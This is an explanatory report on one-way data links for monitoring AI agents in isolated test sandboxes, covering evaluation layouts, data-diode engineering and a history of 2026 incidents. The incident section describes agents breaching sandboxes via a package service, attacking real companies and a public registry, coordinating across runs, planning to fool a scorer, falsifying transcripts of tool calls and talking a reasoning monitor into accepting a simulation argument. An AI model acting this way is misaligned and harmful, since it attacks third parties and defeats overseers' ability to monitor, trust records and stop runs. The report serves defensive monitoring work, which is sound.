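# One-way data paths for monitoring AI agents in isolated test environments

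## What an isolated agent test is, and what one-way monitoring would have to do

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that takes many steps towards a goal. To test capable models as agents, developers and outside evaluators set a task, such as breaking into a practice server, and record how far the agent gets. Because the agent writes its own commands, testers run them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have no route to the internet. The people who need to follow the test often work elsewhere, so they depend on a monitoring feed of transcripts, tool calls, system logs and network records. Any link that carries this feed out of the sandbox could also be a way out for the agent.

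Operators of classified networks and industrial plants have long had a similar problem. They use data diodes, which are hardware links that can physically carry data in only one direction. They also use guards, which check the content of each transfer between two networks and pass only what their rules allow, and segmentation, which divides a network into zones with controlled connections. Whether any of these methods can let remote observers watch an agent live without giving it a usable way out depends first on where the parts of the test are located.

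### One command, from the model to the sandbox and back

Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is a convenient example because its documentation is public and several other evaluators use its sandboxes. The *Sandboxing* page describes a toy task in which the model must check whether a file named bar.txt exists in the current directory.

The inference server, the machine that runs the model, outputs text that includes a request to use a file-listing tool. This request goes to the harness, the software that passes tasks and tool results to the model and sends the model's commands to the sandbox. The harness issues an ordinary listing command inside the sandbox, which runs it and returns the printed result. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the inference server, where the model either answers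 or requests another command. A real test repeats this loop many times.

The model therefore never interacts with the sandbox directly, and only the sandbox is isolated. By default, Inspect cuts off network access for processes inside the sandbox. The harness can still reach the network, including the model's provider, and so can tools that run in the harness, such as web search. If an evaluator supplies a custom configuration for Docker, the common container software, it replaces Inspect's default, and Docker then allows outbound internet access unless the configuration includes a line that turns it off.

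The transcript also has gaps, because it contains everything the model wrote but records only the printed output of the model's commands. Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the last part of any output above 10 megabytes and still report success. A program that a command started in the background may print nothing. Finding out what happened inside the sandbox, rather than what the model requested, also requires the machine's own records.

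### Where the model runs

In layout A, the model runs outside the sandbox and only its tools run inside. Inspect works this way. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* reports that the institute has helped the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and two evaluation organisations, METR and Apollo Research, adopt its sandboxes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives outside testers advice that fits the same layout. It advises them to run cybersecurity tests in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API (the interface through which software calls the model), and to keep the API keys outside the sandbox.

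That remaining connection carries traffic both ways at every step, so a diode can't replace it. The agent can also examine this connection. In one exercise at AISI, a sandboxed agent worked out how the institute routed and authenticated its API calls through an internal proxy, and a single call returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models. Staff hardened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to get the same information. AISI is also considering whether agents might attack the harness through the material it takes back from the sandbox.

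Layout A is convenient for observers because the model's text originates outside the sandbox. Staff with access to the inference server can read it there, including tool calls, without any link to the sandbox. A one-way link out of the sandbox would mainly add system and network records showing which processes ran, which files changed, and which addresses a program tried to reach. Those records are useful for filling gaps in the transcript, but observers would already have most of their information from the inference server.

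In layout B, the inference server, harness and sandbox all sit behind the same boundary, so the agent's whole loop runs inside it and needs no outside connection. Everything the observers see, including the transcript, must therefore cross the boundary. Someone must also bring in the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which developers guard closely.

Layout B appears feasible. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the US Department of War announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks. These are agreements to deploy systems, not working agent tests, but they suggest that developers will put models inside closed networks for some customers. Inspect also supports machines with no outside connection, provided that evaluators load the sandbox images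 and helper programs beforehand.

Some arrangements fall in between. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) contrasts IronClaw, an agent system that confines certain tools, with NemoClaw, which launches the whole agent in a sandbox. Sandboxing all of the agent's software removes several gaps between confined and unconfined tools, but it matches layout B only if the model also runs inside the sandbox.

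OPSWAT, a company that sells diodes, has proposed them for containing agents, arguing that a link with no physical return path leaves an agent no software rule or proxy to exploit. This is right about the link itself. In layout A, however, the diode would sit beside a two-way connection that the test needs, and the agent could still try to exploit that connection. The diode could be the sole network link during the test only in layout B.

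### Who watches, and what they need

The developer's own staff are the most obvious observers, but they are not always on site. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models reached real computer systems during tests. The misconfigured environment belonged to an outside evaluator, so Anthropic was the remote party. Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI may run a test themselves or observe someone else's.

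According to the White House, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to have their own safety monitoring team and an outside auditor by the end of December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters in The Jerusalem Post, December 4, 2026). By the same date they will announce a process for internal controls, which should, among other things, ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later. The pledges are voluntary, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor could work from written reports, but one who wants to watch a dangerous test in progress will need a data feed, quite possibly on a network that belongs to neither the developer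 nor the evaluator.

All these observers need the same three things from the arrangement, and a design can easily supply one while failing on another.

Monitors have to see events as they happen so that they can decide whether to end the run. A complete log that arrives the next morning is enough for an auditor's report but too late for that decision. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now advises evaluators to monitor the model's thinking, actions and network activity continuously.

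The agent must gain no outbound capability, meaning the power to choose an outside destination, send to it and act on its reply. An agent that can only place bytes in a feed with a fixed destination does not have this capability. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, describes two dangers at the boundary with the internet. A malicious agent may send out data that the sandbox holds, or it may use the sandbox to attack other systems. The agent could leak data through a fixed feed, since the feed's contents include the agent's own words. The feed would be of very little use for attacks, because the agent can neither choose its destination nor receive a reply.

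Another boundary lies between the sandbox and the host computer it runs on. AISI's guidance treats isolation from the host and isolation from the network separately, and a diode helps only with the network. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox gains whatever connections the host has, so a one-way link can contain that agent only if the host machines are also behind it.

Finally, someone must be able to stop the run. Anthropic advises that a monitor should alert a human and end the exercise when the agent goes outside its permitted scope. In its own cyber evaluations, Anthropic also uses a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before the tool call runs. Such a classifier has to sit between the model and the sandbox, so a monitor that only receives a one-way feed can't block actions this way. Even an order to stop the run has to travel against the direction of the feed or reach the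 test by another route.

These needs conflict. With no feed, the agent has nothing to exploit, but nobody is watching it. An ordinary network cable lets observers watch and intervene, but it also gives the agent a two-way connection.

### Two older uses of one-way links

Data diodes have two established uses, in networks that hold classified information and in safety-critical facilities, especially nuclear power plants (Story and den Besten, 2026, *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*). The diodes usually point in opposite directions in these two settings, and each direction is based on a formal rule.

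The rule for secrets comes from Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, a mathematical model of what it means for a computer system to be secure. The model gives a security level, written *sl*, to every subject *s* (an active program) and every object *o* (a file, for example). In its usual form the rule has two halves:

- *s* may observe *o* only if *sl(o) ≤ sl(s)*
- *s* may modify *o* only if *sl(s) ≤ sl(o)*

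A program working at the level "secret" can read a public file but cannot write to one, so information can only move upward, even when the program is untrusted. A diode pointing into a classified network has the same effect between networks. It lets data in but not out, so the secrets stay inside even if an attacker has taken over the machines that hold them.

Kenneth Biba took up the validity of information in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). His example is a database of interstate transport routes. A large number of users need to read it, a few military logistics programs depend on it in an emergency, and almost nobody should be able to change it. No single secrecy level can express "everyone may read, no one may write", so Biba added a separate integrity level, *il*. Under his strict policy, the one that now usually bears his name, the inequalities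 turn round:

- *s* may observe *o* only if *il(s) ≤ il(o)*
- *s* may modify *o* only if *il(o) ≤ il(s)*

A trustworthy system accepts nothing from a less trustworthy one. A diode that only lets data out of a power plant enforces this rule in hardware. Engineers and head office receive the readings, but an attacker on their network cannot send anything back through the link to the controllers.

Agent monitoring needs a diode that points outward, as a plant's does, because the feed has to leave the test environment. But a plant's operators trust the plant and use the diode to keep outside threats out, whereas in an agent test the untrusted party is inside and writes part of the feed. An outward diode still prevents any reply from returning through it, so the agent cannot act on one, but it guarantees nothing about the content that leaves. The classified network's diode does contain an untrusted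 insider, but it does so by letting no data out, so remote observers would see nothing.

A monitoring feed from layout B breaks both rules. The enclosure holds secret weights and the observers are at a lower level of secrecy, so the feed moves information downward, which Bell and LaPadula's rule forbids. The observers' computers are more trustworthy than the agent's output, so under Biba's strict policy they should not read it. Biba also described a milder "low-water mark" policy, under which a subject may read less trustworthy material but its integrity level then drops to match, so the new *il(s)* is the smaller of *il(s)* and *il(o)*. He proved that under this policy, however many programs pass information along, the object at the end of the chain never has higher integrity than the one at the start. In an agent test, a transcript therefore remains untrusted however often it is copied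 or converted, and a program that has read it deserves less trust than before.

Biba distinguished external threats, where one part of a system corrupts another, from internal threats, where the part itself is malicious or wrong. He explicitly excluded internal threats from his report and left their prevention to program verification. This means proving in advance that a program does what it should. Developers have no such proof for a large language model, which is a large part of why they test it in a sandbox.

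Neither field's experience fully applies to isolated agent tests. Years of service at a nuclear plant are good evidence that nothing comes back through a diode, but very little evidence about what a hostile author on the sending side could do. Classified networks have been designed with hostile insiders in mind from the beginning, but their diodes normally carry data into the more secret network, not out of it. When those networks release data to less secret ones, they rely on guards to check it.

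## How agents got out of test environments in 2026, and when anyone noticed

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents under test had attacked real computer systems. No published account describes an agent getting out through a monitoring link. OpenAI's agents got out through a service that supplied software to the sandboxes. Anthropic's used an internet connection left open by mistake, and AISI's used one the institute had given them on purpose. It took between about three days and about seven months for anyone to notice, although the organisations had records of what the agents were doing for almost all of that time.

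### A package service with two sides

OpenAI ran each test in its own container, a type of isolated environment. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, these containers had no direct internet access. But many tasks need extra software packages, which programmers normally download from public registries. OpenAI therefore hosted its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. Agents requested packages from Artifactory, which could fetch material from outside and keep a copy.

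Artifactory replaced a direct internet connection with an indirect one. An agent that could make it fetch something other than a package had full outbound access. Agents did this several times by exploiting flaws in the software, some of them previously unknown. On July 9, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet directly, and the agent then went through Artifactory.

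Artifactory also connected the sandboxes to one another. OpenAI had given many of them the same login, so agents in separate runs could read what others had stored and began leaving notes, with no break-in needed. After OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July and removed the shared login, agents started putting messages in folder names. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that this took only the permissions needed to install packages. OpenAI had invited Wijk and Cotra, from METR, and Greenblatt, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between July 8 and July 13. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI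 models and datasets. No barrier between the test environment and the internet would have kept the runs apart.

The agents had a reason to look for ways out of the test environment. In their test, ExploitGym, a model must turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack, and some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In either case, a persistent agent with an unsolvable task will try whatever connections it has, including those that the testers think of only as supporting infrastructure.

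### Ten weeks at OpenAI

The earliest file that agents are known to have written to Artifactory dates from April 20. On May 8, during a training run, an agent working on a spreadsheet task needed online files it could not open. It tried and failed to get online through Artifactory, leaving a file behind. On May 12, another agent wrote a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had a database file it was missing. Other agents found such notes the next day and started adding their own.

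By May 26, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI observed an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access, but Artifactory stayed in service.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security tool alerted staff that something in the research environment was scanning for open network services. The responders got much of the diagnosis right, tracing the scanning to the evaluation and recognizing that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. More data might not have changed that decision, since the responders already knew that the agents were using the service in ways nobody had intended.

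The run continued for another week, until the volume of agent activity took Artifactory down late on July 4. The outage triggered an alert on July 5, and this time responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs of an administrator-level takeover. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the vulnerable functions and brought up a rebuilt copy. OpenAI's responders had identified the message board more than a week earlier, but according to the company, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response still did not know about it or see why communication between agents mattered.

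Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

The agents reached Hugging Face's production systems early on July 11 by using login credentials that users had exposed online and exploiting flaws in the company's own software. By July 13 they had run commands on 41 of its production workers (programs that process datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

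Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The alert that led OpenAI to its agents came on July 19 and was unrelated to Hugging Face. Agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and a security tool detected unusual account activity around Artifactory. Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its response. OpenAI therefore recognised its part in the attack nine days after the breach began and twelve days after the agents got online.

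OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which automatically checks a model's reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made it with hindsight. It also does not show that the page would have come before the agents got out, since they had been online for about three days when the breach began. To prevent the breach, the page would also have needed a different response from the one on June 27. OpenAI has since written new rules for stopping runs.

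### What the OpenAI transcripts left out

The outside review is the best check on how complete the records were. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, along with the contents of the main message board. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how well its safeguards worked and how well it responded. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI is therefore the only source for when its staff noticed what was happening.

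Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some of these gaps came from container resets, and an unknown number of transcripts seem to end early. The reviewers estimated they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the reviewers had to reconstruct the order of events across runs. A few agents also exchanged information through outside services, which the message board data did not cover.

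In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had tampered with the system that executes tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. These false entries are worse than the gaps described earlier, where a background program prints nothing. The reviewers found only small, obvious experiments, but could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the monitors read some other record, and neither account explains the difference.

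The agents planned to mislead the automated scorer but showed no sign of falsifying their reasoning, which often described the deception explicitly. In this incident, the model's text was therefore a better guide to what the agents were doing than the results from the sandbox. Observers who receive both in one feed need to know which is which, because an agent that controls its sandbox may be able to change the results.

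The volume of the transcripts was also a problem. Many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the reviewers used about $400,000 in computing credits to have AI agents read them. Those AI readers made mistakes that the reviewers took some time to catch. No human observer could have followed more than a thousand test agents live, so a monitoring feed at this scale is useful only if software reads most of it.

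### An open connection that nobody had checked

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. All three involved environments belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation company.

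Each prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. As Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), these models, unlike OpenAI's, did not need an unknown software flaw to get online.

In one incident, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. Four runs attacked the real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of its production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded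 that the target was real. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations whose systems its models had entered, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, adds a fourth incident that the first review missed. It dates from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first review had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and the agents overlooked a set from environments that also had internet access. Staff came across this set in August, about seven months after the incident, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found no further cases of similar severity.

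Anthropic admitted in August that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. When that failed, nothing else was in place to verify that the sandbox was sealed or to interrupt a run that got out. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor could have reacted hours late and still cut some of them short.

However, a monitor's effectiveness depends partly on what it reads. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the recorded incidents and found that those able to block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. A separate set of monitors, which examine a model's reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's reasoning included a long argument that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted it. This is a reason to treat OpenAI's estimate about its own monitoring with some caution,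 because it relies on much the same kind of evidence. Network records don't have this weakness. If a sandbox is supposed to have no internet access, a successful connection to a public address shows that something is wrong, regardless of the model's reasoning.

METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to Anthropic's employees. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR researchers were getting the same access to internal systems as staff. METR does not appear to have published findings on the incidents by early December, so the public account of them is still Anthropic's own. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is separate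 from the investigation and relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report.

### Internet access on purpose

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and so that it could measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. The agents therefore did not escape when they reached the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst, a Mythos 5 agent offered harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

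The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. This was by far the fastest response in the 2026 cases.

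Luck also played a part. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* notes that the Tor traffic looked odd because the agents already had legitimate internet access. If the agent had used only its permitted connection, the same actions might have gone on for longer. AISI acknowledges that the alert came from general monitoring and that AISI had nothing built to monitor the evaluation in real time. It has since searched around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

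Open internet access makes monitoring harder. In a sealed environment, any successful outside connection is cause for alarm. At AISI, a monitor would have had to distinguish a permitted download from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, from a malicious contribution to a project there. Agents also used GitHub to leave public messages and reusable accounts for agents in other runs, and some of those agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents had done much the same on an internal server.

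### Missing records and unused ones

Missing or false records made the OpenAI incident harder to reconstruct, but they don't explain why it took so long to detect. The agents' messages were on OpenAI's own server for weeks. Staff saw signs of trouble in May and June and investigated again in July, but the people who could have called a halt didn't have the full picture. Similarly, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack on the company, but nobody connected them or raised their priority in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

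Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Live monitoring would probably have helped most here, because the open connection was an obvious fault that a remote observer could have recognised from network records alone, and a one-way feed could have carried those records.

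The same feed would have helped less at OpenAI. It could have shown the June 27 evidence to more people, perhaps including some with a lower tolerance for risk, but somebody would still have had to end the run. Artifactory would also still have been a two-way route. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this environment and restricted the other routes out.

The table lists the connection, the records and the delay in each case. It divides OpenAI's case into two parts, before and after Artifactory was rebuilt, because staff had already caught the agents once by then.

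| Case | Connection that existed | What was recorded | Who saw it, and how late | Where the process failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 12 to July 5 | Sandboxes to a shared package service, and from there to the internet | Agents' notes on the service; a network-scanning alert | An internal team after about two weeks; responders on June 27 and again on July 5, nearly eight weeks after the first note | Staff saw the records but let the run continue |
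| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 8 to 20 | The rebuilt package service | Messages; transcripts with small gaps and some false entries; security signals at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach on July 16; OpenAI on July 19 and 20, nine days after the breach began | Mostly unused records; the missing ones hampered the later review |
| Anthropic, three incidents disclosed in July | Internet access left open by mistake in a partner's environment | Transcripts and network logs | Anthropic's reviewers on July 23 and 24, up to about three months late | Nobody had read the records closely |
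| Anthropic, fourth incident | The same kind of mistake, with the same partner | Transcripts | Anthropic's staff in August, about seven months late | Nobody had read the records, and the first search missed them |
| AISI, July 25 to 28 | Internet access granted deliberately | Transcripts and network traffic | AISI's security team on July 28, up to three days late | No monitor was watching the evaluation live |

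## How a data diode carries data in one direction

A sandbox's network records could have revealed the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests. Such a record can be a line of text showing which program connected to which public address, and when. A diode alone usually can't deliver that line to an observer, because the program that writes the log and the program that collects it normally need replies. Vendors therefore add a proxy, an intermediary program, on each side of the diode and call the combination a unidirectional gateway.

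### A log record crosses the link

A logging program may send its records over TCP, which requires replies from the receiver. The two computers exchange three messages to open a connection, and the receiver then acknowledges data as it arrives. Chan and Zhou (2022), in *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid*, explain how gateways handle this for power grid control equipment. The sending proxy acts as the server that the equipment would otherwise contact. It completes the opening exchange, then accepts and acknowledges the record, so nobody has to change the logging program. In OPSWAT's gateway, the sending side instead opens the connection itself and reads from the data source, according to the company's *TCP Streaming with MetaDefender Optical Diode*. In both designs, the two-way communication takes place only between the data source and the sending proxy.

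The gateway then discards the TCP wrapping and puts the record into simpler packets that need no reply. Chan and Zhou call this component a protocol breaker, and it may also encrypt the data or add error correction. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026), part of the government's security manual, requires protocol breaks at each network layer of a cross-domain solution, which is the set of controls that connects a secret network to others. A break stops malformed or unusual connection traffic from reaching the other network, but the text of the record still passes through.

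Next, the packets cross the diode. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) describes a Dutch model. Light arrives through a fibre from the sending network, and a photocell turns it into an electrical signal. That signal drives a light source, which shines into a second fibre leading to the receiving network. The port on the receiving side can't turn light into an electrical signal, so nothing can travel back to the sending network. The device contains no software, firmware or memory, so an attacker has nothing to reprogram.

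On the far side of the diode, the receiving proxy reassembles the record and opens a new TCP connection to the observers' log collector. The collector acknowledges the record as usual, but the proxy does not pass the acknowledgement back. Even if an attacker took over the proxy and tried to send the acknowledgement back, the diode could not carry it.

The acknowledgement that the logging program received therefore means only that the sending proxy has the record. If the record is lost after that, the sandbox's logs will still show a successful delivery.

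The sending proxy also has a two-way connection to machines that the agent may control, and the proxy's software may have flaws. An agent that took over the proxy could choose what went into the monitoring feed, but it still couldn't receive a reply through the diode.

### Missing hardware and software rules

Administrators often call a firewall one-way when it lets only the computers inside a network open connections. Replies still come back through those connections because TCP requires them. The difference is serious in an agent test because an agent that can act on replies is close to being able to send data out.

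An administrator can also set a firewall to drop every incoming packet, but the firewall is still a computer with working connections in both directions, and a wrong rule or a software flaw can reopen the path. Chan and Zhou prefer diodes for this reason. A physical law enforces a diode's direction, whereas a firewall relies on digital logic that needs regular updates and that people often misconfigure. The 2026 incidents included both kinds of failure, a configuration mistake in Anthropic's tests and software flaws in OpenAI's.

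Arbit Cyber Defence Systems' *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE Security Target Lite* (2025) notes that routers and firewalls do not stop unwanted information hidden in allowed traffic. A diode doesn't stop this information either when it travels in the permitted direction.

Some vendors sell "software diodes", which use a program to enforce the direction and vary widely. Cogent DataHub's *Using Data Diodes* describes a mode in which industrial data software discards all incoming application data before processing it. The operating system still handles TCP's control packets, so an attacker can still target that part of the system.

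genua's *cyber-diode Technical Information* (2024) describes a more careful design, with a firewall on each side and a small program called the Oneway Task between them. Each runs in a separate compartment on a microkernel, a very small operating-system core that controls how the compartments communicate. According to genua, an attacker would have to break out of a restricted relay program, gain administrator rights in its compartment, and then find a flaw in either the Oneway Task or the microkernel. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has approved a closely related product for networks classified as secret. However, the case for this design depends on such a flaw being unlikely, which is the vendor's own claim.

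The Oneway Task also lets success or failure messages travel back to the sender, so the sender can learn whether a transfer worked. For this reason, genua advertises the device as more reliable than an optical diode. In an agent test, these messages are a very narrow return path, and someone who controlled the receiving end might be able to convey information through their pattern. Chan and Zhou have a similar doubt about proposals to add a reverse channel to a diode, because it is unclear how much of the advantage over a firewall would remain. If the safety of a test depends on the agent getting no reply at all, the evaluator should use a hardware diode and find another way to deal with lost data.

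### What certification does and does not test

The Dutch diode is certified at EAL7, the highest assurance level in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. At this level the developer must supply a formal model of the security policy, and evaluators examine the design as well as the finished device. Ton (2023), in *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10*, reports that evaluators spent all ten days of penetration testing on perturbation attacks, which try to disturb a device's normal operation. They verified that no signal from the receiving network could reach the diode's other connections, and measured how much such a signal weakened on its way to the power supply.

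The tests are good evidence for a narrow claim that holds only under certain conditions. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh assume that diodes pointing the same way are the only connection between the two networks. They also assume that the device is physically secure and that nobody on the receiving network can control its power, since switching it on and off could send a signal back. Ton calls the product "critically dependent" on its operating environment. A forgotten maintenance cable between the networks, for example, would give data a way back even if the diode still worked.

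The evaluation also considered an attacker on the receiving side, a user or program that tries to send something back. In an agent test, the attacker is the agent, which is on the sending side. The certificate therefore supports the claim that no reply can return, but it does not cover what the agent puts into the feed.

A certificate also doesn't guarantee that data will arrive. Arbit Cyber Defence Systems claims EAL7 for its own diode and states that the one-way policy does not guarantee that information entering the device will come out. A diode that lost every packet would still satisfy the policy. The company's communication software is optional and not part of the evaluated product, so a buyer of a complete gateway can't assume that the certificate covers the proxies.

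The Dutch certificate applies only to the specific product version in its evaluated configuration, and TrustCB's *Certificate* (2025) disclaims any warranty. Under the worldwide agreement on Common Criteria certificates, other countries recognise components only up to EAL2, and under the European agreement generally only up to EAL4. The Australian Signals Directorate still requires evaluated diodes in one-way gateways between networks, and a high-assurance evaluation if one of the networks is secret or top secret.

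### Sending data without acknowledgements

Ordinary network traffic can fail on a diode before TCP is involved, because earlier steps also depend on replies. Ethernet devices first negotiate the settings of their link, and this fails if the sending device detects no signal coming back. The sending computer must then find the hardware address for the receiver's network address, normally by sending a request over the local network and waiting for an answer. Encrypted connections also require the two sides to exchange messages, and according to Cogent DataHub, the common encryption protocol SSL is unavailable across a hardware diode.

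A TCP sender uses the receiver's acknowledgements to identify missing data and resend it, and to slow down when the receiver is running out of room. Acknowledgements can't return through a data diode, so a gateway has to replace both functions. The designer has to decide in advance how fast to send and how much loss to prepare for.

Gateways commonly build on UDP, a protocol that sends self-contained packets without opening a connection. UDP doesn't replace lost packets or adjust its sending speed. The sender can't look up the receiver's hardware address over a one-way link because no reply can come back. An administrator can enter the address by hand, or the sending program can broadcast to every device on the link, which works well when only one device is listening.

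The sender uses a rate limit instead of the receiver's reports about free space. It stays below a speed that the receiver handled in earlier tests. If the receiver later falls behind because it is busy with something else, the sender keeps sending at the same speed.

The sender can transmit each packet twice to guard against the losses that remain. If each copy has an independent probability *p* of being lost, the probability of losing both is *p*². A loss rate of one in a million would become one in a trillion. But losses often come in clusters, and a single cluster can remove both copies if they are sent close together, so the second copy is much more useful if it is sent some time after the first.

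Forward error correction gives similar protection with less extra data. In its simplest form, the sender takes two packets, *A* and *B*, and combines them bit by bit into a repair packet *P*:

*P = A ⊕ B*

The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If *A* is lost, the receiver can recover it as *B ⊕ P*, and if *B* is lost, as *A ⊕ P*, so one extra packet protects against the loss of either original. More powerful codes add *r* repair packets to a group of *k* data packets, and the best of them let the receiver rebuild the group from any *k* of the *k + r* packets. Such a code can't restore the missing data if more than *r* packets in a group are lost.

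Finally, a checksum shows whether the received data is complete. The sender calculates a short value from the data and transmits both, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the values differ, something is wrong, but the receiver can't request the data again through the diode. Someone has to request another copy by a different route or accept the gap.

### Why a $70 diode lost data

Story and den Besten measured how well these substitutes work. They built a diode from two converters that link copper network cable to optical fibre, plus a splitter that divides a beam of light. The parts cost about $70 in spring 2025, far less than most commercial diodes. One branch carried the sender's light to the receiver, and the other carried it back to the sender's input so that Ethernet negotiation would succeed. They covered the receiver's transmit port with electrical tape. Unlike the certified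 Dutch device, theirs still had a transmitter on the receiving side, so it stays one-way only as long as nobody removes the tape and attaches a fibre.

They then sent 1 gigabit of random data (125 megabytes) from one computer to another, usually 10,000 times at each setting, and compared checksums. For the baseline, they wrote a minimal program with no error correction, so one lost packet made the whole transfer fail. The program also recorded which packets went missing.

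On Linux, 99.99% of the packet loss happened because the receiving program read too slowly. An operating system keeps incoming packets in a temporary buffer until a program collects them. Linux limits this buffer to 213 kilobytes by default, and at 1 gigabit per second that much data arrives in under two milliseconds. If the program pauses for longer, the buffer overflows and the computer discards new packets. Other causes lost about one packet in 50 million. The main problem was therefore that the receiver could not report its free buffer space to the sender, and a better fibre would hardly have helped.

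When the receiving program used a single thread, or sequence of instructions, to both read packets and write them out, every write briefly stopped it from reading. Using a separate thread for writing largely solved this. Larger packets also helped on Linux, because the program had fewer of them to handle. With no rate limit, 9.85% of transfers succeeded with payloads of 1,472 bytes, compared with 99.95% at 65,507 bytes. Enlarging the buffer to 8.4 megabytes cut failures to at most one in 10,000 at any setting, but doing so on Linux requires administrator privileges.

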